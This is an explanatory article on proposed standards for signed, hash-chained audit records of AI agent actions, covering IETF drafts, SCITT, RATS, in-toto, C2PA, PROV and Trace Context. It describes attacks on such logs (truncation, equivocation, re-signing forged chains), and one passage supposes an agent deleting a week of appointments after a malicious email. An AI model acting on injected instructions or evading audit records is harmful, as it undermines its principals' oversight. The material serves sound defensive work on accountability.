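# Open standards for recording and attesting what AI agents did: the work at the IETF, OASIS, CoSAI and the Linux Foundation

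## What a record of an agent's action is, and how a proposal becomes a standard

An AI agent is software, usually with a language model at its core, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents deploy code, send messages, change databases and make payments, often without a human approving each step. Most software already logs what it does, but companies use different log formats, and the company that runs an agent can usually edit the agent's log afterwards. Several groups have therefore proposed common formats for records of agent actions that an outsider could check. Individuals and companies have posted some of these proposals as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards. Others come from CoSAI, an industry coalition under the standards consortium OASIS, and from TRACE, a project at the Linux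 Foundation. None of these proposals was a finished standard in early December 2026.

Part of the demand comes from regulation. The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the international standards body ISO is in the final stage of drafting an information model for AI logs. Sahu (2026) points out in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that neither prescribes a common record format with protection against tampering.

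### One calendar event

Suppose that user-123 asks an assistant, agent-42, to arrange a meeting, and the agent creates a calendar event by calling a tool, the calendar service's programming interface. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses this action to illustrate what a record might contain. The sample record lists agent-42 as the actor and user-123 as the party it acted for. It gives the target (calendar.service), the operation (create_event) and the time (10:00 UTC on 14 May 2026). It also gives the permission in force, a scope called calendar.write that was to expire at 11:00, and an identifier that points to an earlier record of the user's request.

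A week later user-123 disputes the event, and an auditor from another company has to resolve the dispute. The record has entries for who acted, for whom, and with what permission, but the auditor may not be able to trust them. The agent, the company that operates it, or the calendar service might have written the record, and somebody might have edited it since. The operator's software might have filled in calendar.write without user-123 granting that permission. The sample also has no field for the event's title or guests, so the auditor could not tell from this record alone whether the agent booked the meeting that the user wanted.

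People use several overlapping words for the remedies. Logging means writing events down as they happen. For example, the calendar service appends a line to a file with agent-42, create_event and the time. Auditing is a later step, and a company can log for years without doing it. In an audit, a person or a program compares the records with something else, such as the user's request or the permission in force at 10:00.

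Provenance is information about where something came from and which steps and parties produced it. Tracing it starts with the result, here the calendar entry, and goes back to the call that created it, then to agent-42, and then to the request by user-123. The calendar service's log would supply only the first of those steps, because the service did not receive the conversation between the user and the agent.

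An attestation is a signed statement that something is the case, which others can check against the signer's key. If the calendar service signs a statement that agent-42 created the event at 10:00, the auditor at least knows who made the claim. The much narrower term "remote attestation" means evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software was running on a machine and how it was configured. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues write in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that its purpose is to let one end of a network exchange know whether the other end is in an intended operating state. For the calendar event, remote attestation could show that the agent's machine was running an approved version of the program with its logging component switched on, but not that user-123 wanted the meeting.

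The word "attestation" causes some confusion. A vendor that advertises "attested" actions may mean hardware evidence or only that it signed its own log. Kühlewind and Birkholz use "attestation" for the whole range, from an agent's statements about itself to evidence from a remote attestation service, so readers of any of these proposals have to check which kind it offers.

### Signatures, hashes and the problem of identical bytes

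A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signing algorithm computes a short value, the signature, from the private key and a sequence of bytes. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches those bytes, and the check fails if even one bit has changed. Sahu's format uses the Ed25519 signature algorithm, which has 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.

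A hash function needs no key. SHA-256, a common one, turns an input of any length into a 32-byte value. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. A record can therefore contain the hash in place of the data. If it contains the hash of a confidential prompt, an auditor who is later given a prompt can confirm that it is the same one.

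Both tools work on bytes, and this makes trouble for JSON, the text format that many of these proposals use. These two lines hold the same data:

```
{"actor":"agent-42","operation":"create_event"}
{ "operation": "create_event", "actor": "agent-42" }
```

A program that reads the first line and saves it again may well produce the second. A signature over the first then fails, although nobody tampered with the data. The usual solution is canonicalisation, a set of rules that turns the same data into the same bytes every time. The signer applies the rules before signing, and the verifier applies them before checking the signature.

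Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, defines one such set of rules. Software removes the spaces between elements, writes numbers as JavaScript does, sorts the names inside every object (including nested objects), keeps lists in their original order, and encodes the result as UTF-8. In the RFC's example, 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.

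Most of the awkward cases involve numbers. JavaScript stores numbers with limited precision, so whole numbers are safe only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. Above that, two different integers, such as two account numbers, can be converted to the same text, and a signature over one would also be valid for the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such values as strings.

Formats that canonicalise can still use different rules. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) uses RFC 8785 and signs with Ed25519. Sahu's draft also signs JSON with Ed25519, but it puts the outermost fields in its own fixed order, starting with the step identifier, and sorts alphabetically only inside one of them. Software that applied RFC 8785 to one of Sahu's receipts would produce different bytes and reject a valid signature. The draft leaves open whether a later version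 should switch. The older JSON Web Signature standard avoids canonicalisation by encoding the data once as an opaque block and signing exactly that block, but the record then no longer looks like ordinary JSON.

### A chain of three records

Signing each record separately leaves a gap. Someone could remove a record from the middle of the log, and the signatures on all the others would still fit. A hash chain addresses this by putting into each record, inside the signed part, the hash of the record before it. Take three records from agent-42's day, where H stands for the hash:

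| Record | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent-42 reads the calendar of user-123 | none, start of the chain |
| 2 | agent-42 creates an event at 10:00 | H(record 1) |
| 3 | agent-42 deletes three other events | H(record 2) |

Suppose someone changes 10:00 to 15:00 in record 2. When the auditor runs the check, the signature on record 2 no longer matches its contents. The hash of the altered record also differs from the hash inside record 3, so the link between the two records is broken as well.

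To hide the change, the forger needs the private key. With it, the forger can re-sign record 2, but must then also correct the link in record 3 and re-sign that record. The chain then checks out, and only someone who had kept the old record 3, or its hash, would notice. A hash chain therefore protects well against someone who gets only the log file, but weakly against the company that holds the key, because detecting the company's changes depends on copies held by other people.

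Sahu's draft includes test data for a similar case. The first receipt records a policy decision about an agent's attempt to publish a software package for a user named alice. The second, dated 12 seconds later, records alice's approval and carries the first receipt's hash. If someone replaces "alice" with "mallory" in the first receipt, a correct verifier reports a bad signature at line 1 and a broken link at line 2.

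Removing records from the end is far easier and requires no key. If someone deletes record 3 and gives an auditor only records 1 and 2, the auditor sees a complete and valid chain, with no sign of the three deleted events. Record 1 starts the chain correctly, record 2 contains the correct hash of record 1, and both signatures are valid. Record 2 doesn't refer to record 3, because record 3 did not exist when the signer produced record 2.

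Security researchers have long known about this problem. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call it the truncation attack and note that it is natural because an intruder most wants to erase the entries from just before the break-in. They found that the main earlier schemes for secure logs, including one with a hash chain, were all vulnerable to it. In their own scheme, the logging machine merges each new signature into one combined signature for the whole log, then replaces its signing key and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in later cannot produce a valid combined signature for a shorter log.

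That scheme assumes the machine can be trusted until someone breaks in. With agents, the suspect may be the operator, who has run the machine from the start. Such an operator could save the combined signature made after record 2 and present it with the shortened log. So the evidence that record 3 existed has to be kept somewhere the operator cannot reach. The minimum Sahu describes is a signed note with the chain's identity, the number of records and the hash of the last one. An independent party could countersign the note, or a transparency log (an append-only register that outsiders can check) could hold it. The note also has to be recent, since an old one would match an earlier, shorter version of the chain. Sahu's format does not require any of this, because some of the systems it is meant for have no network connection and no outside party within reach.

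### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed these exact bytes, and any other conclusion needs further evidence.

A signature does not prove that the record's content is true. If the operator's software wrongly enters user-123 instead of user-456, the signature is still valid. The time in a record is whatever the signer's clock showed. The scope calendar.write in a signed record is the signer's claim about a permission. To establish that user-123 granted it, the auditor would want something that user-123 signed, or at least a record from the system that issued the permission.

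The signature also does not prove whose key it was. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign an invented chain from beginning to end and enclose the matching public key, and every check inside the log will succeed. The final step of Sahu's procedure therefore requires verifiers to compare the public key with one they obtained from outside the log.

It also does not prove that the log is complete. Records may be missing from the end, or the signer may never have recorded an action. Sahu rejects claims such as "this log shows everything the agent did" because the format cannot support them. It can support the narrower claim that nobody without the key has altered the existing records.

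### From one person's draft to an RFC

Sahu's and Farley's receipts are incompatible because they order their fields differently. To fix that, people have to agree on one set of rules; better cryptography will not help. At the IETF this starts with an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may write and upload. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status and any opinions in them are the authors' alone. A draft expires after six months unless its authors post a new version.

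An individual draft therefore carries no endorsement from the IETF. Press releases sometimes blur this, and the drafts themselves look official. Kumari (2025) makes the point in *Just because it’s an Internet-Draft doesn’t mean anything... at all*, which is itself an Internet-Draft and lists its intended status as "Standards Track". Authors fill in that line themselves. The words "Network Working Group" at the top of many individual drafts, including Sahu's, are a historical leftover and refer to no actual group. The file name is a better guide. Working group drafts have file names that start with "draft-ietf-" and the group's name, while "draft-sahu-" means that a person called Sahu uploaded the draft.

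If no existing group covers the subject, the draft's supporters can ask for a "Birds of a Feather" session, or BoF, at an IETF meeting. The decision to schedule one rests with the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which is made up of the IETF's chair and area directors and approves its standards. According to the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page, the session should establish whether a good charter is possible, whether enough people will do the work, and whether anyone would adopt the result. A topic generally gets two BoFs at most. Some BoFs are only for early discussion, but one meant to lead to a working group should have a concrete charter, according to the IETF's *BoF Coordination Meetings* page. A BoF is optional, and a proposal that convinces an area director can go straight to chartering.

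The charter sets out what the new working group will produce. The chairs can then ask the group to adopt an individual draft. If the group agrees, the draft gets a "draft-ietf-" name and the group takes control of the text. The group may make large changes, and a company that brought the draft cannot veto them. The group can also abandon a draft after adopting it, and the IETF has a document state for this. If the work goes well, the chairs hold a final round of comments within the group, called a working-group last call, and then send the document to the IESG.

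The IESG next asks the whole IETF community for comments, and anyone may reply. This second last call runs for at least two weeks, or at least four if the document did not come from a working group. If the IESG approves the document, it appears in the IETF's permanent publication series as an RFC (Request for Comments). A new standard enters as a Proposed Standard. To become a full Internet Standard, it needs at least two independent implementations that work together and are in wide use. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) and a later IETF version of it describe these rules. The document is meant to replace the current rules and was in working-group last call in July 2026.

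An RFC number does not prove that a document is a standard, and Salz and Bradner stress that many RFCs are outside the standards track. RFC 9334, the remote attestation architecture, is a product of the IETF but has only "Informational" status. RFC 8785, which sets out canonicalisation rules, is also Informational and did not go through the IETF's process. It was an independent submission, which the RFC Editor publishes at its own discretion without taking a position on the document's value.

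The full path from proposal to standard takes years. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) was online as an individual draft by October 2022. It became SCITT, an architecture for transparency logs on which several agent proposals rely. A working group took it over, with a milestone of submitting an architecture by December 2023. The last draft is dated 10 October 2025, and Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) published the result as RFC 9943, a standards-track document, in June 2026. The process took more than three and a half years, including eight months between the final draft and publication. Sahu's draft, by comparison, dates from August 2026.

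### OASIS, CoSAI and the Linux Foundation

OASIS is a non-profit consortium, founded in 1993, where companies, public bodies and individuals develop standards for software and data exchange. Its best-known standards include OpenDocument, a file format for office documents, and SAML, which lets people use one login for many services.

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an OASIS project that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched in July 2024. It publishes guidance and tools for building and running AI systems securely.

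The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, such as the Linux kernel and the cloud software Kubernetes, and gives them legal, financial and administrative support. It also hosts work on specifications. One of these, SPDX, is a format for listing the components of a piece of software, and it later became an ISO standard.

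## Existing provenance standards that the proposals build on

The proposals for agent records borrow heavily from older standards for software packages, computer hardware, photographs, research data and website performance. Each of these standards only partly suits agents.

### SCITT: registering a signed statement

SCITT began with a problem in software distribution. A company that ships a program also makes claims about it, such as a list of its components or the result of a security scan, and may later want to remove an embarrassing claim. Birkholz and colleagues designed the architecture to keep companies accountable for the claims they sign.

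An issuer, for instance the software company, first signs a statement in COSE, a compact binary format for signed data. The signed part must name the issuer and the subject, which is what the statement is about. The content can be anything. The issuer may encrypt it, or sign a hash of it if it is too large or too sensitive to send elsewhere.

The issuer or its representative then submits the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. For example, a service might accept statements only from ten named companies, or from anyone who can authenticate. If the statement passes, the service appends it to the log and returns a log receipt, a signed proof of registration. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the statement and the log receipt together offline.

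The service must also register its own policy in the log and always apply the latest version. An auditor can therefore rerun an old registration under the policy in force at the time and check whether the service followed it. But the service doesn't have to examine a statement's content, and registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. A false statement stays in the log, and the issuer can correct it only by registering a newer one about the same subject.

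SCITT is further along than some agent drafts suggest. Birkholz and colleagues published it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, but Kühlewind and Birkholz still cited it as an Internet-Draft when they updated their audit architecture in September. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, had already updated the same reference in August. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) also published the format for log receipts as a Proposed Standard in June, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942). According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, a specification of the service's programming interface was waiting for the RFC Editor in July. The page also listed 14 related drafts from individuals, eight of which concerned AI systems or agents.

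### How a log proves that it contains an entry

A log with a million entries is too big to send to everyone who wants to check one of them, so many logs arrange the hashes of their entries in a Merkle tree. SCITT permits several designs. Steele and colleagues describe in detail the one from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling wrote for web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm which site it has reached.

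The log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, remains. With H for the hash function and || for joining bytes together, the rules are:

```
entry:  H(0x00 || data)
node:   H(0x01 || left || right)
```

The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Eight records, numbered 0 to 7, give this tree:

```
                    root
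              /              \
          [0-3]              [4-7]
         /     \            /     \
     [0-1]    [2-3]     [4-5]    [6-7]
      / \      / \       / \      / \
     0   1    2   3     4   5    6   7
```

To check whether record 7 is in the log, an auditor hashes it and combines the result with the hash of record 6, which the log supplies, to get node [6-7]. The log then supplies [4-5], which gives [4-7], and [0-3], which gives the root. Three hashes are enough for eight records because each step doubles the number of records covered. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. When the number of records is not a power of two, the tree is lopsided and some proofs are shorter. In Laurie and colleagues' seven-entry example, the last entry needs two hashes and the others need three.

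The log receipt contains these hashes and the log's signature over the root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving out the root, so that the auditor's software has to compute it from the record before checking the signature. The software then can't accidentally accept a valid signature while skipping the proof.

This inclusion proof covers the log at one moment. To find out whether somebody has rewritten the log since, the auditor needs a consistency proof. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four records, which is the node [0-3] in the tree above. The log sends [4-7], the auditor hashes the two together, and if the result equals the new root, the first four records are unchanged. Other sizes take more hashes, but never more than 21 for the log with 1,048,576 records.

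Consistency proofs help detect when a hash chain has been truncated. If the operator registered all three of agent-42's records, later removing the third from the log will cause a consistency check to fail, provided someone other than the operator has kept a root that covers that record.

### When a log shows people different versions

A dishonest log operator can equivocate by showing different trees to different parties. For example, one tree includes the record in which agent-42 deletes three events, and a second tree omits it. The operator signs both roots, then gives the first to user-123 and the second to the auditor. Every proof is valid within its own tree, so neither of them notices the discrepancy. Laurie and colleagues concede that an operator can evade their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

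User-123 and the auditor can detect equivocation only by comparing the signed roots they hold. If the roots differ for the same number of entries, they have evidence that the log's operator cannot deny, because the log's key signed both. Laurie and colleagues call such exchanges "gossip" and leave open how they should work. Birkholz and colleagues require SCITT logs to prevent equivocation but let each service choose how, mentioning trusted hardware, consensus protocols and cryptographic evidence as possible means. Receipts from these logs must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. Toraman, whose draft puts action receipts into SCITT logs, therefore warns that registration alone does not protect an offline holder from equivocation. Somebody also has to monitor the log and check its consistency proofs.

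*Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from transparency.dev, describes a witness as a party that remembers which states of a log it has signed. It signs a new state only after checking a consistency proof from the old one. One witness is enough to confirm that a log only grows, but the log's operator could show different versions to different witnesses, so readers should require signatures from several.

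Suppose there are 15 witnesses and the auditor accepts a root only if 10 of them have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need 20 signatures, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. The auditor gets this assurance without contacting user-123. But the number of witnesses means less if they depend on each other. transparency.dev counts 15 special-purpose witness devices with custodians around the world, but a single team, TrustFabric, is behind that network. Witnesses also don't check what the entries contain, so they would sign for a log full of false records as long as existing entries weren't changed or removed.

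### Agent actions in a SCITT log

Because SCITT accepts any content, an operator could register the record of the calendar event unchanged. The operator would be the issuer, and the subject could be an identifier for the agent's session, so the auditor can request every statement about that session. Registration also gives the record a date that the operator did not choose. If the log registered the record at 10:01, the operator can't have invented it a week later when user-123 complained.

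Completeness is harder to ensure because issuers can register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a log receipt. This works for software because the customer has the package and can refuse to install it. A browser can likewise refuse a certificate that no log has registered. But if agent-42 deletes three events and the operator never registers the record of those deletions, the auditor has no statement to reject. The calendar service could require a log receipt before every deletion, but it would then have to wait for the log, and SCITT allows logs to deliver receipts some time after registration.

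A log may register statements in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, unless its policy rules this out. For example, an approval at entry 40 was not necessarily signed before a payment at entry 41. Including a hash of the approval in the payment record would show that the approval came first.

Log receipts also reveal the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only notices of data breaches, where anyone who receives a receipt for one notice learns how many came before it. A log for a single company's agents would reveal roughly how busy those agents are, which is a reason for companies to share a log.

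### RATS: what software was running

A log protects a record after it arrives, but it doesn't guard against a doctored program that wrote false records from the start. Remote attestation addresses that earlier stage. Its designers describe uses such as a bank system that won't interact with a computer in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that releases a confidential machine-learning model only to a protected part of a customer's device.

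In the RATS architecture, Birkholz and colleagues call the machine under examination the Attester. It produces Evidence, a set of claims about itself, such as the hashes of the programs it loaded. A Verifier compares the Evidence with known-good values, which might come from the software's maker. The Verifier also relies on the hardware manufacturer to vouch that the machine can produce Evidence securely, for example because its signing key never leaves the chip. It then issues an Attestation Result, and the Relying Party applies its own rules to that result to decide whether to deal with the machine.

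In the calendar example, the server that runs agent-42 is the Attester and the calendar service is the relying party. A cloud provider or a security company could be the Verifier. In a passport arrangement, the server would send its Evidence to the Verifier, receive a result, and show that result to any service that requests it. In a background-check arrangement, the server would give its Evidence to the calendar service, which would forward it to the Verifier and get the result back. An agent that contacts dozens of services would probably do better with the passport arrangement, because the background check may reveal details of the operator's systems to each service.

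A machine could report false information about itself. RATS addresses this by having each layer of software measure the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and signs the result or stores it securely. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can measure an application. A tampered bootloader cannot change its own measurement, because the earlier layer has already taken it. Trust in the whole sequence depends on the lowest layer, which the manufacturer vouches for.

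For agent records, the most useful application to measure is the recorder. If the Evidence shows that the recorder is unmodified and that its signing key never leaves protected hardware, the operator cannot use that key to re-sign a forged chain. This is an improvement over a plain hash chain. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in several ways, and with agents, the party suspected of tampering may own the server.

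Even accurate Evidence does not show how an agent behaved. An agent could book the right meeting, then delete a week of appointments after reading a malicious email, and the hashes of its program and language model would be identical both times. Many agents also call a model on another company's servers, which the agent's own machine cannot measure. RATS covers devices with several parts, where each part produces Evidence and a lead part collects it. An agent could use the same arrangement, but only if the model's provider agreed to take part.

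### in-toto and SLSA: claims about files

in-toto is a format for claims about software. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement connects a claim, the "predicate", to a "subject", which is a set of files with their hashes. A separate field gives the type of claim. In simplified form, a statement might contain:

```
subject:         calendar-client.zip, SHA-256 9f2c...
predicate type:  build provenance
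predicate:       build service B made this file from source version 7e1a...
```

A signed envelope contains the statement. To check a file against the statement, a customer hashes the file and looks for the same hash in the statement's subject. Only the file's contents affect the hash, so renaming the file doesn't prevent a match but altering it does.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a customer can rely on such claims. At its lowest level for builds, the software's producer only has to supply provenance. At higher levels, the build service generates and signs the provenance, and keeps the signing key away from the steps that the developer controls. SLSA recommends a provenance format but does not require it. In November 2025, SLSA put out a release candidate for version 1.2 for comment, which added a second set of levels for how a project manages its source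 code (SLSA, 2025).

The higher build levels reflect the principle that the party under scrutiny should not write its own record. This principle carries over well to agents. The calendar service, or a gateway between it and agent-42, could record what the agent did, as the build service records a build.

The subject is harder to apply to an agent's actions. If agent-42 emails the guests about the meeting, the operator could use the hash of the email as the subject, but mail servers add lines to a message in transit, so the guests' copies would no longer match. Hashing only the text avoids this, but if the agent sends the same reminder twice, both statements have the same subject, and the auditor can't tell from the subject whether there were two emails or one. The hash of a short text can also reveal what it said, because an outsider who suspects that the email contained only the word "Approved"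 can hash that word and compare the hashes.

The operator might instead use the email's message ID, a string that mail software attaches to each message. Release 1.1.0 of in-toto allows any immutable identifier in place of a hash, although its developers strongly recommend hashes. A message ID would distinguish the two reminders but would not establish what they contained, since the sender's software chooses the ID and could attach it to any text. A useful record of an email would therefore need both the message ID and a hash.

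A deletion leaves no file to hash. The operator could hash the deletion request, but the statement would then be about the request, and only the calendar service could confirm that the events were gone. in-toto therefore suits agents that write code or documents much better than agents that send messages, make payments or delete data. SCITT is more flexible because the issuer chooses the subject's identifier, which can stand for a person, a device or an organisation as well as a file. An in-toto statement can also be the content of a SCITT statement.

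### C2PA: history attached to media files

C2PA is a standard for recording where photographs, videos and other media files came from. It is named after the group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

A camera or editing program that supports C2PA writes a manifest, usually inside the file. The manifest contains assertions, for example that the camera took the picture at 10:00 or that an editor cropped it. The camera or program lists the hashes of these assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim. One assertion holds a hash of the picture, so nobody can move the manifest to a different picture without detection. Each C2PA program that later edits the picture adds its own manifest, which names the earlier version as an ingredient.

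An agent that makes or edits images can use C2PA unchanged, and the manifest can record that a generative model produced the picture. For other actions, C2PA has the same difficulty as in-toto, because a payment, for example, produces no media file that could hold a manifest. Manifests are also easy to remove. Many websites strip embedded data from uploaded images, so a missing manifest raises no suspicion, whereas an auditor needs a record whose absence would be noticed. The signature identifies the program or the company responsible for it, but does not prove who authorized an edit.

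### W3C PROV: a vocabulary for who did what

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a common way to describe the provenance of data. PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a calendar event. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person or an organisation as well as a piece of software, so in PROV user-123 is an agent too. Slightly simplified, the calendar event looks like this in PROV's own notation:

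```
wasGeneratedBy(event, create_event)
wasAssociatedWith(create_event, agent-42)
actedOnBehalfOf(agent-42, user-123, create_event)
```

The third line makes PROV attractive for agent records because it names the delegate, the responsible party and the activity the delegation covers. If agent-42 asks a second agent to send the invitations, one more such line extends the delegation chain. PROV also treats responsibility as shared, so user-123 keeps some responsibility for what the delegate does.

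PROV is only a vocabulary, and anyone can write these three lines about anyone. It defines no signatures, so the third line does not prove that user-123 agreed to anything. It also has no standard terms for the scope of a permission, such as calendar.write, or for when the permission expires. A writer can group PROV statements into a "bundle" and name the bundle's author. This would help an auditor keep the operator's account separate from the calendar service's when the two conflict, but the author's name is also an unsigned claim. A format that adopts PROV's terms therefore needs another way to prove its claims, for example by signing the bundle and registering it in a SCITT log.

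### Trace Context and OpenTelemetry: connecting records across services

Large websites often pass a single click through dozens of programs, and when the page loads slowly, engineers need to find the one that caused the delay. W3C's Trace Context standard helps by giving the whole operation one identifier, which travels from program to program in a line of each web request:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
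```

The long string is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout. The shorter one after it identifies the step that sent the request, and each program replaces it with an identifier for its own step before calling the next program. The first two digits are the version number, and the last two can signal that the caller is recording the trace.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project under the Linux Foundation's Cloud Native Computing Foundation, supplies tools for collecting records of what programs do. A program reports each step as a "span" with a start time, an end time and other details, and the software assembles the spans into a tree. The project has also been defining common names for details of language-model calls, such as the model used and the number of tokens processed.

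For the disputed calendar event, a shared trace ID would let the auditor match the entry in the calendar service's log to the agent's record of the conversation with user-123, even though different companies hold the two records.

Tracing was designed for finding faults, where missing data does little harm, and busy systems often keep only a small sample of their traces. Spans have no signatures, so whoever stores them can change them, and any program can copy an existing trace ID or invent a new one. A service may also start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, so the trace can break between two companies, where an auditor most needs it to continue. Kühlewind and Birkholz think that Trace Context could be a basis for linking audit records, but that it would need extensions for identity, delegation and the state of authorisation.

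The table compares what each standard provides by itself. PROV is the only one with a built-in term for delegation, but it has no signatures for verifying a delegation claim.

| Standard | Subject of the record | Signer | Tamper evidence | Support for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT | Anything the issuer can identify; originally software | The issuer signs the statement and the log signs the log receipt | Signatures and an append-only log; exposing equivocation takes comparison or witnesses | None built in, though the content can describe it |
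| RATS | The state of a machine and its software | Usually the Attester signs the Evidence and the Verifier signs the result | Signatures, and measurements that start in hardware; no log of actions | None |
| in-toto and SLSA | Files, matched by hash | The software's producer, or the build service at higher SLSA levels | Signature and file hash | None |
| C2PA | A media file | The camera or program, or the company responsible for it | Signature and file hash, but anyone can strip the manifest | None; earlier versions appear as ingredients |
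| W3C PROV | Any entity, activity or agent | Nobody | None | "Acted on behalf of", without standard terms for scope or expiry and without proof of consent |
| Trace Context and OpenTelemetry | A request and the steps that follow from it | Nobody | None | None; only which step called which |

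## Signed receipts for single actions: two company drafts

The existing standards do not specify what a record of an agent's action should contain. Two individual Internet-Drafts propose an action receipt, a signed record of one action or attempted action by an agent, to fill this gap. Tom Farley of ScopeBlind wrote one, and Tora Toraman of NordenSoft wrote the other. Each company also publishes software that produces its receipts.

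### Farley's format: a receipt for each permission decision

ScopeBlind publishes protect-mcp, a security gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a widely used way for AI models to call outside tools. Farley points out that MCP has no built-in access control or auditing. The gateway sits between the agent and the tool, checks each call against a policy and signs a receipt for the result. It can block forbidden calls or run in a "shadow" mode that only logs.

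If agent-42 creates the calendar event through such a gateway, the receipt might look like this, with the hash and the signature shortened:

```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "create_event",
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:a8f3...c91e",
    "session_id": "ses_7f8a2b",
    "issued_at": "2026-05-14T10:00:00Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b"
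  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b",
    "sig": "6b1f..."
  }
}
```

The issuer is the decision maker, here the gateway, and its identifier comes from the first 12 characters of its public key. The decision can be "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval". With "require_approval", the gateway holds the call until a person approves it. The time comes from the issuer's own clock.

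This receipt doesn't identify user-123 or agent-42. Farley defines no field for the principal in a decision receipt. A receipt can refer to the agent indirectly, through an optional hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permission the action needs and a timestamp. If two gateways check the same call and both include this hash, an auditor can match their receipts, provided they used the same timestamp.

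The event's title and guests are also absent, because Farley forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts. A receipt may instead contain a hash of the tool's input, so someone who has the input can later show that it matches. The field for that hash can also hold a preview of the input's first 256 characters. This weakens the ban, since many tool inputs are shorter than that and could appear in full.

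The policy digest identifies the rules that the gateway applied. The software hashes each policy file separately, lists the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and then hashes the list. If it joined the files and hashed the result, two different sets of files could have the same digest, because "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc". If the operator publishes the files, the auditor can recompute the digest and read the rules. Without the files, the auditor can tell only whether two receipts fell under the same policy.

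### Checking a receipt offline

The gateway signs the canonical payload with Ed25519 and writes the signature as 128 hexadecimal characters. An auditor checks it as follows:

1. Determine the layout. Some software still uses an older "flat" layout, with the payload's fields directly beside the signature, and the signed bytes are then the whole receipt without the signature. A verifier that applies the wrong rule will reject valid receipts.
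2. Canonicalise the payload, which should give the same bytes that the gateway signed.
3. Look up the issuer's public key by its identifier, using a source outside the receipt.
4. Check the signature over those bytes with that key and the algorithm that the receipt specifies. If the check fails, reject the receipt.

The auditor can do all this offline, but only if they already have a copy of the key. Farley recommends that issuers publish their keys at a fixed address on their websites.

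A valid "allow" receipt still doesn't show that the event exists. The gateway may have permitted the call just as the calendar service went down. Farley says proof of execution needs another receipt, which the software would issue after the tool returns, but none of the draft's six receipt types is for that purpose. They cover access decisions, agents' encounters with restricted tools, when agents start and stop, spending checks, and the results of contests and formal debates between agents.

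Receipts can also form a hash chain, but this is optional. A receipt without a link may start a chain or belong to none, and the format does not distinguish the two cases.

### What changed between April and August

The worst error in version 01, which Farley posted in April 2026, was that it gave two conflicting instructions for signing a receipt. One was to sign the canonical bytes, and the other was to sign a SHA-256 hash of those bytes. Two companies could each have followed the draft and still rejected each other's receipts. A reader, Sam Gardner, noticed the contradiction, and Farley corrected the second instruction in version 02.

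Michael Msebenzi then built an independent verifier from version 02 and found further problems. For example, the draft did not specify where in a receipt to put the link to the previous receipt. In version 03, from August, the link goes inside the signed payload.

Version 01 also had a field for the identity of the software that checked the receipt. This could not work, because checking happens after signing and any addition to the payload invalidates the signature. Farley has removed the field. The April version also recommended rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old, so an auditor who investigated user-123's complaint a week later would have had to reject the relevant receipts. Version 03 limits this advice to receipts presented as proof of a current permission.

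Unlike the April version, the August version also warns that a chain can lose its most recent receipts without detection and that a permission does not prove that the action was carried out.

Farley lists 11 implementations, but this number overstates adoption because the list includes no outside company that issues receipts in this format. ScopeBlind and its Veritas Acta project made eight of the 11. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit reads and validates receipts but does not sign them, and an AWS project evaluates policies without producing receipts. The last is Rekor, a public transparency log, for which Farley reports a proof of concept.

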